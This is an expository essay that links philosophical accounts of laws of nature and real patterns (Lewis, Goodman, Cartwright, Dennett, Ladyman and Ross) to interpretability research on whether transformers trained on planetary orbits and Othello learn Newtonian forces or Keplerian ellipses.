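Newtonian mechanics eventually failed, at first only for very fast bodies and very precise measurements. Newton's formula for a body's kinetic energy is ½mv². In Einstein's relativity it is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ now stands for 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The table gives both energies as multiples of mc².

| Speed | Newton | Relativity | Newton is too low by |
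|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.005000 | 0.005038 | 0.75% |
| 0.5c | 0.125 | 0.155 | 19% |
| 0.9c | 0.405 | 1.294 | 69% |

For slower bodies, the relativistic formula is approximately

½mv² × (1 + ¾v²/c²)

so the error shrinks with the square of the speed. For a ball thrown at 20 metres per second it is about 3 parts in 10¹⁵, far too small for anyone to notice. Strictly speaking, though, Newton's formula is wrong for everything that moves. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, uses kinetic energy as an example of two theories that fit the same data until someone collects data under more varied conditions. (Liu's relativistic formula includes the energy mc² that a body has at rest, which one has to subtract to get the comparison above.)

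Newton's theory also has errors that can't be expressed as percentages. Wilczek (2004), in *Whence the Force of F = ma?*, points out that force doesn't appear in the basic equations of quantum mechanics or in the foundations of general relativity. Several assumptions that people routinely make alongside F = ma are also false. Mass isn't exactly conserved, and magnetic forces between moving charges don't obey Newton's third law. Wilczek therefore thinks of F = ma as a language for expressing insights about motion rather than a recipe for calculating it.

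Wilczek explains that this language works because ordinary objects settle into stable internal states that take a lot of energy to disturb. When two billiard balls collide, their electrons and nuclei mostly stay as they were, so a few numbers, such as the balls' positions and velocities, are enough to predict what happens. Force also has some basis in nature, since it is roughly the rate at which momentum changes with time, or energy with position, and modern physics still uses both momentum and energy. The brevity of Newton's description therefore depends on how matter is built, even though the description isn't exactly true.

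### Laws as the best summary

Some philosophers think a statement is a law simply because it is part of a very good summary of the facts about the universe. John Stuart Mill suggested this in 1843, Frank Ramsey revived it in 1928, and David Lewis developed it from 1973 onwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* describes this *best-system account*. Someone who knew every particular fact about the universe, past and future, could organise those facts by choosing some true statements as axioms. Everything that follows logically from the axioms would be a theorem.

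A system is *strong* if its theorems carry a lot of information about the world, and *simple* if its axioms are few and short. It is easy to make a system strong but not simple by making every truth an axiom, or simple but not strong by making "2 + 2 = 4" the only axiom. The laws of nature are the generalisations that follow from the system that best balances strength and simplicity.

The best-system account gives a sensible answer to an old puzzle about why some regularities seem to be luck and others don't. Suppose that no solid sphere of gold or uranium is ever a mile across. The lack of gold spheres seems to be luck, because someone with enough gold could make one, whereas a uranium sphere would blow up long before it got that big. On this account, the statement about uranium already follows from the physics of uranium. The statement about gold would have to be an extra axiom, which would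 make the system longer and add hardly any information.

The account also allows laws about things that never happen. Newton's first law concerns bodies with no force acting on them. There are probably no such bodies, but the law can still follow from a system that is worth having for other reasons.

On this view a law is a compression of events, and which compression is best is a fact about nature. Opponents object that a summary can't explain what it summarises. If F = ma holds only because of how all bodies happen to move, including a particular ball, then using it to explain that ball's motion seems circular. Defenders answer that showing how an event fits a pattern with many others does explain it, even if nothing forces events to follow the pattern. This is probably the main disagreement over whether laws are more than summaries.

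Newton's laws don't qualify as laws on Lewis's original account, because he requires every statement in the system to be true. Most philosophers accept this and expect the real laws to come from a later theory. The account therefore cannot credit a summary that is slightly wrong but very useful. Dorst's *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature* argues that the balance of simplicity and strength was always the wrong standard, and proposes a different one.

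### Simplicity depends on the vocabulary

Lewis himself found the main difficulty, in 1983. Take any system S you like, however long and messy. Invent a predicate F, and let it apply to a thing exactly when that thing is in a world where S is true. Now consider a system with one axiom:

Everything is F.

This axiom is as short as an axiom can be, and it is as strong as S because it is true only in worlds where S is true. If S were a complete list of every event in history, the one-line system would be the simplest and strongest possible. Every true generalisation, including the one about gold, would follow from it and would therefore be a law.

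Nelson Goodman raised a related problem about prediction in the 1950s. He defined an object as *grue* if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Until that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are equally short and fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds dug up after that date.

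The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is more complicated than "green", because which definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose a community has grown up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. They would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

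One can do the same to F = ma by defining a body's "smass" as its mass until 2050 and twice its mass afterwards. In terms of smass, the ordinary law needs two clauses, F = smass × a until 2050 and F = ½ × smass × a from then on. The shorter law, F = smass × a, also fits every experiment so far, but it implies that everything will become twice as hard to push in 2050.

Lewis replied by restricting the vocabulary. According to PhilPapers' *Best-Systems Analyses*, the statements in competing systems may mention only *natural* properties. Things that share a natural property, such as mass or electric charge, really resemble each other, whereas two grue emeralds might not, since one could be green and the other blue. Lewis's invented predicate F expresses a highly unnatural property, so "everything is F" is excluded.

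This solves the problem if there is a fact about which properties are natural, but it gives no way to find out which ones are. Physicists can show that mass gives them short and successful theories, but until 2050 a community that used smass would claim the same for its own vocabulary. If the properties in our physics are not the natural ones, the best theory people could ever write down might not contain the laws. In 2009 Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender proposed dropping the restriction to natural properties and accepting that each vocabulary has its own best system. This makes room for laws of biology and economics, but it makes every law relative to a vocabulary.

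Computer scientists have measured how much the vocabulary can matter. If K₁ is the length of the shortest program that produces some data in one programming language, and K₂ is the length in another, then

|K₁ − K₂| ≤ C

where C depends on the two languages but not on the data. The reason is that a program in one language can always begin with a translator for the other, and C is the length of the longer of the two translators. With enough data, C hardly matters. With a fixed amount of data, someone can choose a language so peculiar that C is larger than everything else. Lewis's predicate does this by hiding a complete history of the universe in the dictionary.

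### Laws for situations that never occur

In the best-system account, laws summarise what happens. Nancy Cartwright objected, in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), that the fundamental laws of physics don't do this. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. But two protons repel each other electrically about 10³⁶ times more strongly than gravity pulls them together, so the law is badly wrong if it is meant to give the force they actually exert on each other. Adding "when no other force is acting" makes the law true, but then it covers almost nothing that happens.

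Most physicists would reply that the law gives gravity's contribution to the total force, and that such contributions add as vectors. Cartwright answered that only the total force is real, and that people introduce the contributions to calculate it. But the rule for adding them has factual content whether or not each one exists separately, because experiments can test it. If physicists remove the charges from two bodies, the remaining force is the one the law of gravitation gives. They can also check that the forces from several springs pulling at once add as vectors.

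Cartwright later made a different argument, using an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath. A banknote blows around a city square in the wind, and no physicist can calculate where it will land. Physicists assume that F = ma holds for the banknote and that the forces are just complicated. Cartwright thinks the evidence supports F = ma only where people can build a working model of the forces, which usually means a laboratory, a machine or a solar system. Her view is hard to refute because no one has tested the law in the other cases. But it oddly implies that air molecules that obey the law in a wind tunnel might not obey it when they push the banknote around the square.

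Idealisation starts even earlier. Feynman noted that the mass of a chair can be defined only approximately, because nobody can determine exactly which atoms belong to the chair and which to the air, dirt or paint.

### Patterns in noisy data

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that a description can be about something real without being exact. Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs. People predict each other very well by talking about beliefs and desires, but brain scientists may never find anything in the head that corresponds neatly to a single belief. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists take seriously even though they are mathematical points and not pieces of matter. The paper contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett ever lost, which is just as precisely defined but has no use.

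To explain the difference, Dennett used a grid of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which makes five black bars. A computer then gives some of the dots the wrong colour. A list of every dot's colour, which Dennett called the *bit map*, takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A description can instead state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the bit map.

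Whether the bars pass depends on how many dots are wrong and on how cleverly one lists them. The position of one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits. A better code exploits the overall share p of wrong dots, and needs about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits for all the exceptions together. The rule itself adds perhaps a few dozen bits to either method.

| Wrong dots | Bits to list each position | Bits with the better code |
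|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

With 25% of the dots wrong, listing the exceptions takes more than twice as much space as the bit map, but the better code still saves about 170 bits over the bit map, before counting the bits needed to state the rule. So the bars are real even if nobody has thought of that code. At 50%, knowing the rule doesn't help in guessing any dot, so the pattern is gone.

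If someone wrote the same dots as a string of digits, almost no one would see the bars, but the shorter description would still exist. Dennett also ruled out shortening the description by giving the whole grid a name such as "F". A system of names has to cover all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible grids, so the names would need about 900 bits each. This is also a good reply to Lewis's predicate, because a one-word theory isn't short once the word's definition is counted. It doesn't help with grue, because which words need defining depends on whether people start with "grue" or "green".

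Dennett thought that more than one pattern could be correct. Suppose Jones predicts dots using the bars and is wrong 25% of the time. Brown notices some order in Jones's errors and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Listing the exceptions takes about 258 bits for Brown and 730 for Jones, so Brown's description is shorter as long as the extra rules take less than about 470 bits. But Jones can make each prediction much faster, and if they were both betting on the dots, Jones might earn more. Dennett thought engineers trade accuracy for speed in the same way when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday work.

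### Gliders

Dennett's other example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. With exactly two, it stays as it is. With exactly three, it turns on. Otherwise it turns off. These rules are the whole physics of the grid, and they have no exceptions and no noise.

A *glider* is a group of five cells that turns into a copy of itself every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. To find where a single glider on an otherwise empty grid will be after 4,000 ticks, one can apply the rule to the cells near it 4,000 times, or divide 4,000 by four and move the glider 1,000 cells down and 1,000 across. The shortcut works only if nothing gets in the way. Other groups of cells, called eaters, can destroy a glider in four ticks.

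The glider has a velocity of one diagonal step every four ticks, even though no cell moves and the rule contains no term for velocity. This fits Russell's account of motion, in which a thing moves if it is at different places at different times. Unlike the two stones at the window, two gliders with different velocities also differ in shape, so you can tell from a single picture of the grid which way each is going.

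The glider shows that Dennett's criterion involves more than the length of a description. The starting grid and Conway's rule already give every later grid exactly, and they make a very short description of 4,000 ticks. Describing the grid in terms of gliders mainly reduces the calculation needed to predict it, and the reduction can be enormous. People have shown how to build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and other parts. One that played chess would take about 10¹³ cells, but someone who recognised it as a chess player could often predict what it would do next by looking for a good move, without calculating the state of any cell.

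Dennett insisted that patterns like this have causal power. A restaurant sign offering a free lunch in English will draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York can read it. Changing the colour of the letters affects the crowd much less than changing what they mean, so we should predict the crowd from the sign's meaning. Changing the sign and observing the crowd gives the same kind of evidence as intervening on a network.

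### Too many patterns

Dennett's criterion is permissive. A noise-free grid of bars can be described with bars that start one dot too far to the right. This rule gets nine of the ninety dots in every row wrong (10%). Listing the exceptions takes 422 bits with the better code, and stating the rule takes a few dozen more. The description is still about half as long as the bit map, so the misplaced bars also count as a real pattern. Bars that start two or three dots too far to the right pass too, by smaller margins.

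James Ladyman and Don Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), kept the link between reality and compression but added conditions. To be real, a pattern must be *projectible*, meaning that it supports predictions about data beyond those used to find it. It must also not be redundant, meaning that it captures something no simpler real pattern does. They measured complexity by *logical depth*, roughly how long a computer needs to produce the data from their shortest description, instead of by the length of that description alone.

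The misplaced bars fail the test of redundancy because the correctly placed ones do everything they do more efficiently. The glider passes because deriving the same predictions from the individual cells takes far more calculation. Dennett's lost-sock point fails because it can't be used to predict anything.

Other philosophers have tried to tighten the criterion. Martínez and a co-author at the University of Barcelona start from *conditional Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces some data given some other information as input. Geometry Matters, summarizing work by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, describes a proposal that treats a pattern as less real the more complicated the scheme someone needs to find it in the data. All of these proposals still measure complexity in some language, so they reduce the problem of vocabulary without removing it.

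### World, data set or network

When researchers call a feature real because it helps to describe something briefly, that something could be the world, the training data or the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe structure as compressibility. Their example is a pendulum, whose position at every moment follows from an equation and a starting position and velocity. They think structure passes from the world into the training data, and from there into the model. That is plausible, but structure can be lost or added on the way.

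Poincaré imagined astronomers in a solar system where, by chance, every planet moves in a perfect circle in the same plane. A planet's position would then fix its velocity, so the astronomers would see no need to treat velocity separately. Their theory would be the best summary of their data. They would learn that it was a poor summary of the world only after a massive star passed by and left the planets on elliptical orbits. Similarly, when the ball network receives only throws at 45 degrees, one number per throw describes its data but not the flight of balls in general. The network's calculation is distinct from both, and may use one number, two, or a collection of rules of thumb.

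Ayonrinde and Jaburi are interested in compressing the network. They count an explanation as faithful only if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer, so matching the outputs isn't enough. By that standard, the formula v²/g could be an excellent theory of thrown balls but still be false as an explanation of the network that predicts them, if the network reaches its predictions through different steps.

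The choice of vocabulary causes the same trouble for SAEs as it did for Lewis. Like a best-system account, an SAE's loss balances strength against simplicity. Strength is good reconstruction, simplicity is a low total of feature strengths, and the researcher sets the weight λ between them. The SAE's version of "everything is F" is a list with one direction for every training input. Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 5. SAE directions have length one, so any feature strengths that rebuild the arrow exactly must add up to at least 5, and a single direction pointing along the arrow achieves this minimum. The list would therefore reconstruct all the training data perfectly at the lowest possible penalty, but each feature would only identify one training input. Researchers avoid this by limiting the number of directions, because the loss doesn't penalize the length of the list. Testing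 the features on new inputs would expose the problem, which is the purpose of Ladyman and Ross's demand for projectibility.

Lewis hoped that one system would come out clearly ahead under any reasonable way of weighing simplicity against strength. SAE features that change with the random seed or dictionary size don't meet that hope, though the more stable ones may.

One candidate for a network's natural vocabulary is the set of quantities that later layers can read in a single step, without further computation. In the Othello network, "mine" and "yours" are natural in this sense and "black" and "white" are not, although both pairs describe the board equally well. But a vocabulary that is natural for a network needn't be natural in Lewis's sense, because it depends on how people designed the network and what they trained it to do.

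Millhouse's idea of counting the complexity of an interpretation against it also helps with the result of Sutter and colleagues, who used complicated maps to find an algorithm in networks with random weights. If researchers had to add the map's length to the explanation's, such explanations would no longer be short.

Finally, a researcher has to decide how much error to tolerate. Suppose a network predicts the kinetic energy of particles moving at up to a tenth of the speed of light, and is accurate to within 1%. Newton's formula is off by at most 0.75% over this range, so ½mv² and (γ − 1)mc² describe the network's behaviour equally well at that tolerance. Dennett would say that in some disputes of this kind, no deeper fact could settle which description was right. But if researchers can find a variable in the network that later layers use as the particle's speed, they can set it to half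 the speed of light and read the output. An energy of 0.125mc² would point to Newton's formula and 0.155mc² to Einstein's. The network might also give some other number, because a curve that fits slow particles to within 1% doesn't have to follow either formula at speeds outside the training data.

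## Planetary orbits predicted with Kepler's quantities or Newton's

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move around the sun in ellipses, flattened circles with the sun off-centre. In 1687 Newton explained the ellipses by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. One can predict a planet's next position by continuing its ellipse or by working out the force on it, and both methods give the same answer. Researchers have trained networks to predict simulated orbits and tried to find out which calculation, if either, the networks perform.

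### One orbit and two calculations

This example uses units in which GM, the gravitational constant times the sun's mass, is 1. The sun is at (0, 0), and a planet is closest to it at (1, 0), where the planet's velocity is (0, 1.2).

Kepler's description needs the size and shape of the ellipse. Half of the ellipse's longest diameter is its *semi-major axis*, a, which follows from the planet's distance r and speed v:

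a = 1/(2/r − v²) = 1/(2 − 1.44) = 1.79

The *eccentricity* e is zero for a circle and approaches 1 for a very long, thin ellipse. The *Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector* A combines the eccentricity with the ellipse's orientation. It is an arrow that points from the sun towards the planet's closest point, and in these units its length is e. For a planet at (x, y) with velocity (u, w),

A = (wL − x/r, −uL − y/r), where L = xw − yu

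Here L is 1.2 and A is (1.44 − 1, 0) = (0.44, 0), so the eccentricity is 0.44.

Newton's description needs the force. For each unit of the planet's mass, it is

F = −(x, y)/r³ = (−1, 0)

The table follows the planet around half of its orbit.

| | Closest point | Directly above the sun | Farthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (0, 1.44) | (−2.57, 0) |
| Velocity | (0, 1.2) | (−0.83, 0.37) | (0, −0.47) |
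| Force per unit of mass | (−1, 0) | (0, −0.48) | (0.15, 0) |
| Semi-major axis a | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Vector A | (0.44, 0) | (0.44, 0) | (0.44, 0) |

Kepler's quantities and Newton's are both functions of the planet's state, its position and velocity. The ellipse depends on position and velocity, but the force depends only on position. If another planet passed (1, 0) at a speed of 1, the force per unit mass would be the same, but the planet would move in a circle, with a = 1 and e = 0.

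Now suppose an observer records the planet's position every 0.2 units of time, and the last two records are (0.980, −0.238) and (1, 0). Without any force, the planet would move by the same amount again, to (1.020, 0.238). Newton's method corrects this by the force times the square of the time step:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + 0.04F = (0.980, 0.238)

Kepler's method uses the equation of the ellipse, r = 1.44/(1 + 0.44 cos θ), where θ is the planet's angle from its closest point to the sun. This equation gives the path but not how far the planet moves in 0.2 units of time. To find that, the method uses Kepler's rule that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Here the line sweeps out an area of L/2 = 0.6 per unit of time, or 0.12 per step. The planet therefore moves through 13.7 degrees in one step, again reaching (0.980, 0.238).

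### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The simulations left out the planets' pull on each other, so every planet followed an ellipse.

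Each training sequence listed the positions of the planets and the sun, either every week or every six months. Vafa and colleagues expressed positions in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the average distance from the Earth to the sun. They divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own symbol, or *token*, much as a language model has a token for each common word. The training data contained 20 billion tokens, and the network learned to predict the next token.

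The network's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets often move very little between observations. Repeating a planet's last position gave a squared error only 0.15% as large as guessing the average position on its orbit. The network's error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and about 1,000 times smaller even when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

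### The inductive bias probe

A network's *inductive bias* is its tendency to favour some patterns over others when it has too few examples to determine which is correct. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that has learned a world model should generalise according to the state of the world when it learns a new task. They called their test for this an *inductive bias probe*. Unlike an ordinary probe, it trains no predictor on the network's activations. They avoided ordinary probes partly because these can't show which description of the state the network uses when several can be read from its activations.

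Their simplest example is an agent on a line with five positions. The agent starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it where it is. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The test starts with a network that has already learned to predict legal moves, and goes as follows:

1. Give each position a label of 0 or 1 at random.
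2. Train the network a little further, or *fine-tune* it, on 100 sequences with the labels of their final positions.
3. Collect the network's predicted labels for other sequences.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, until there are 100 fine-tuned networks.

Vafa and colleagues then compared the predictions for pairs of sequences. *Respecting state* measures how often two sequences with the same final position get the same prediction. *Distinguishing state* measures how often two sequences with different final positions get different predictions. Because different positions have the same label half the time by chance, they rescaled both scores so that an uninformative network gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Both scores are necessary because a network that always makes the same prediction would respect state perfectly without distinguishing anything.

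On the five-position line, the transformer always ranked a legal next move first, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. The LSTM, an older type of network, did better, scoring 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did well when the line had two positions and did worse as the line got longer.

For orbits, Vafa and colleagues had to change the test, because two planets almost never have exactly the same state. They made 100 small data sets in which the output was a simple function of six numbers describing the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned the network on each data set, and fitted a simple model, the *oracle*, that received the six numbers directly. If two inputs have similar states, the oracle's outputs for them are similar too. If the network generalises from the state, a graph of the differences between its outputs against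 the differences between the oracle's should follow a 45-degree line. The graph was far from this line. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

### Five formulas for gravity

The same network did badly when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict forces. They first gave it 1% of the true force arrows on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. The oracle predicted them well by copying from the two labelled points with the most similar states.

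They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of the predictions, which they called galaxies. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

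| Sample | Formula for the strength of the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45]/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, and their values never vary by more than a factor of two, because the cosine of any number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1. The simulated orbits covered distances from 0.3 to 42 AU, and the true force on a planet at 0.3 AU is nearly 20,000 times the force on the same planet at 42 AU.

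Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and the search fitted formulas to those predictions rather than finding laws inside the network. Probably no short formula fits the predictions well, so the search returns a different poor fit each time. The same search returned Newton's law for all five samples of the oracle's predictions, so it can find a law when the predictions follow one.

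The oracle had an advantage because it received the masses. A planet's acceleration doesn't depend on its own mass, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow practically the same orbit under very different forces, and no network could work out the force from such an orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, viewed from their common centre of mass. The bodies' distances from that centre give the ratio of their masses, and their orbital period gives the total, so the network had all the information it needed. The results were about as poor. The search returned m₁/eʳ, which correctly decreases with distance but is still wrong.

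In another experiment, in 2025, the same researchers gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor, although all three models could have stated Newton's law of gravitation if asked. A system can therefore fail this kind of test even though it contains the relevant law in some form.

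### Othello boards with the same legal moves

If the networks don't generalise from the state, they may generalise from something coarser. On the five-position line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, and only the ends differ. Distinguishing the middle positions helps a network predict legal moves only by tracking when the agent will reach an end. Similarly, two Othello boards can have different discs but the same legal moves.

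Vafa and colleagues tested this by splitting the score for distinguishing states into two. For the Othello transformer, it was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. All five types of network they tried showed a similar gap, both in Othello and on the line. They also fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board. One type, called Mamba, often misplaced some discs, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

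This result can be reconciled with the earlier Othello experiments, in which linear probes recovered nearly the whole board and editing the network's representation of the board changed the predicted moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that later researchers could read the board linearly even in a single-layer transformer. Those experiments tested the network on the task it was trained on, while the inductive bias probe tests it on a new one. A network could store the full board, use it to find legal moves, and still rely mostly on which moves are legal when it has only 100 examples of a new task.

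Despite these scores, the network can carry over useful information about the board to a new task. Othello training lowered the transformer's score for respecting state from 0.71 to 0.70 and its score for distinguishing state from 0.84 to 0.62. But when the new task was to say which colour had more discs, the training raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. One difference is that the inductive bias probe labels boards at random, so the number of discs of each colour doesn't help to predict the label.

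### Coordinates as unrelated symbols

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the orbit network's design. They first blamed the 7,000 bins. Each bin's token starts with its own list of 768 random numbers, so before training, the tokens for 1.00 AU and 1.02 AU are no more alike than those for 1 AU and 40 AU. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

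Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes for the x and y coordinates to the token lists in Vafa and colleagues' trained network, with an R² of about 0.86 for each. If the probe counts all the bins equally, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When they used the probe's directions to plot the tokens along a circular orbit, they got four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. They argued that a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance if it represents position this poorly.

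The map can't be the whole explanation, though. The same network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so it must have had accurate information about position in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network could store the map non-linearly. Later layers could also compute more accurate positions than the token lists contain.

They studied the effect of the bins in smaller networks trained on simple waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the share of the variation in position that a linear probe missed was roughly

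1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplied the missing share by about 2.5, and doubling the data divided it by about 2.2. The improvement slowed with very large data sets, so using fewer bins helped more than adding data. But too few bins made the predictions coarse.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up. To predict a long path, a network has to use its own earlier predictions as input. A network trained only on perfect orbits handles the errors in those predictions badly, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target. With a suitable amount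 of noise, networks that used coordinates predicted more accurately than those that used bins, whatever the size of the training set.

### Two past points or a hundred

Even with coordinates as input, the best networks didn't represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues finally changed the *context length*, the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's method needs only the last two, as in the worked example, so they compared context lengths of 2 and 100. They trained the networks on orbits with GM = 1, semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2 and eccentricities up to 0.8, including the orbit in the example. They fitted linear probes to every layer and reported the best R² for each quantity.

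| Context length | Ellipse quantities | Forces |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 points | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variation unexplained, compared with 0.1% for an R² of 0.999, so the typical error is about ten times larger. The ellipse quantities are the semi-major axis, half the shortest diameter, and the two components of A. As the context length grew from 2 to 100, the networks gradually became more Keplerian and less Newtonian.

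The network with the longer context was less Newtonian but predicted better, at least on this task. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Suppose each of the last two positions has an error of 0.1 in each coordinate. Estimating the planet's velocity from them requires dividing their difference by 0.2, which gives a typical error of 0.7 in each component, while the planet's actual speed is at most 1.2. With 100 points, such errors largely average out, because a and A are constant throughout the orbit.

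It would be natural to say that one network predicts orbits with ellipses and the other with forces, and Liu and colleagues do say so. But linear probes don't show that later layers use a quantity, and in the network with two points, forces could be readable for a trivial reason. Rearranging the formula for Newton's method gives

F ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous)/0.04

The network receives the current and previous positions and predicts the next one. A linear probe can therefore read the x and y components of the force from any layer that contains all three positions, however the network arrived at its prediction. In the worked example, the formula gives an x component of −0.99, while the true value is −1. The formula becomes inaccurate very close to the sun, where a time step of 0.2 is too long.

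This explanation can't account for everything, because Liu and colleagues' probes also read the strength of the force, which isn't a linear combination of positions. But the strength depends only on distance, and a layer that contains many different functions of position may allow a good linear fit to it. Judging the scores would require a baseline like the one *How High Is 0.6?* gives for Othello, such as the scores of the same probes fitted to networks with random weights.

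An intervention would be more informative. In the two-point network, a researcher could move the activation along the force direction until the probe reads −2 instead of −1 at the planet's closest point. If later layers use that force, the next predicted position should move from (0.980, 0.238) to (0.940, 0.238). In the 100-point network, the researcher could change a to 1 and A to zero, the values for a circle. If the network uses a and A, the prediction should move to (0.980, 0.199). If neither prediction moved, the names "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" would describe only what researchers can read from the two networks.

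### Two opinions of the Keplerian network

If the interventions confirm that one network uses ellipses and the other uses forces, then only the second has understood planetary motion, according to Liu and colleagues. They call accurate prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model, and describe the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter that in effect memorises its training data. In the plain-language summary of *From Kepler to Newton*, they write that its strategy "does not reflect the true physical mechanism".

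In the essay that accompanied the paper, Liu took the more generous view that the Keplerian network is a valid world model and that world models aren't unique. People can judge where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and Liu suggests that people in a parallel universe with the same physical laws might have developed quite different theories of them.

The essay is right that the Keplerian network hasn't merely memorised its data. In these simulations every orbit is an ellipse, including those left out of the network's training data. The semi-major axis is as much a fact about the planet as the force on it, since the planet's state determines both. Force isn't the final account of the mechanism either, because the foundations of general relativity don't include it.

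The best argument for Newton is that forces work in more situations. Suppose something slows the planet in the example from 1.2 to 1 as it passes (1, 0). The force there is the same as before, but the new orbit is a circle. A network that calculates each step from the force and the last two points would be right again as soon as both points came from the new orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 points would fit a mixture of the two orbits, and at first would still predict a path towards the old farthest point at 2.57. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa similarly says that Newton contributed ideas that carry over to new tasks. Liu agrees in the essay that ellipses don't help with chaotic motion, and suggests that training on more varied tasks would favour Newton's approach.

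But Liu and colleagues only speculate that their two-point network would generalise better, and it may not, because the sun's mass was the same in all their simulations. A network could therefore learn the acceleration at each position around this one sun without learning how gravity depends on mass. If the sun's mass doubled, the network's predictions would be wrong, because it would need at least three points to measure the acceleration and work out the new mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the suns ranged from half to five times the mass of ours, so no network limited to two points could have predicted those orbits accurately. The short context makes Newton's method easier to find only when the sun's mass is fixed in advance.

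The training data can also fit more than one law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026; a different Liu) gives an example. Suppose an object moves in a circle of radius 1 at a speed of 1. An inverse-square force of 1/r² produces this motion, but so does a spring-like force equal to r, because both are 1 at this distance. No amount of data about the circle can show which law is right. If the object starts from rest at a distance of 2 instead, its acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. Liu and colleagues' orbits cover distances from 0.1 to 3.6, which rules out the spring-like force within that range, but a network could have the right forces at every distance it was trained on and the wrong ones farther out.

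Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of the world if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects reliably to the thing it models, and supports good predictions. This standard, which would settle part of the dispute, allows for degrees of understanding and doesn't require knowledge of causes. A network that predicted new orbits from their ellipses would understand planetary motion to some degree, and one that could also predict orbits for a disturbed planet or a heavier sun would understand it better. Comparing the two networks this way seems more useful than asking which one has the genuine world model.

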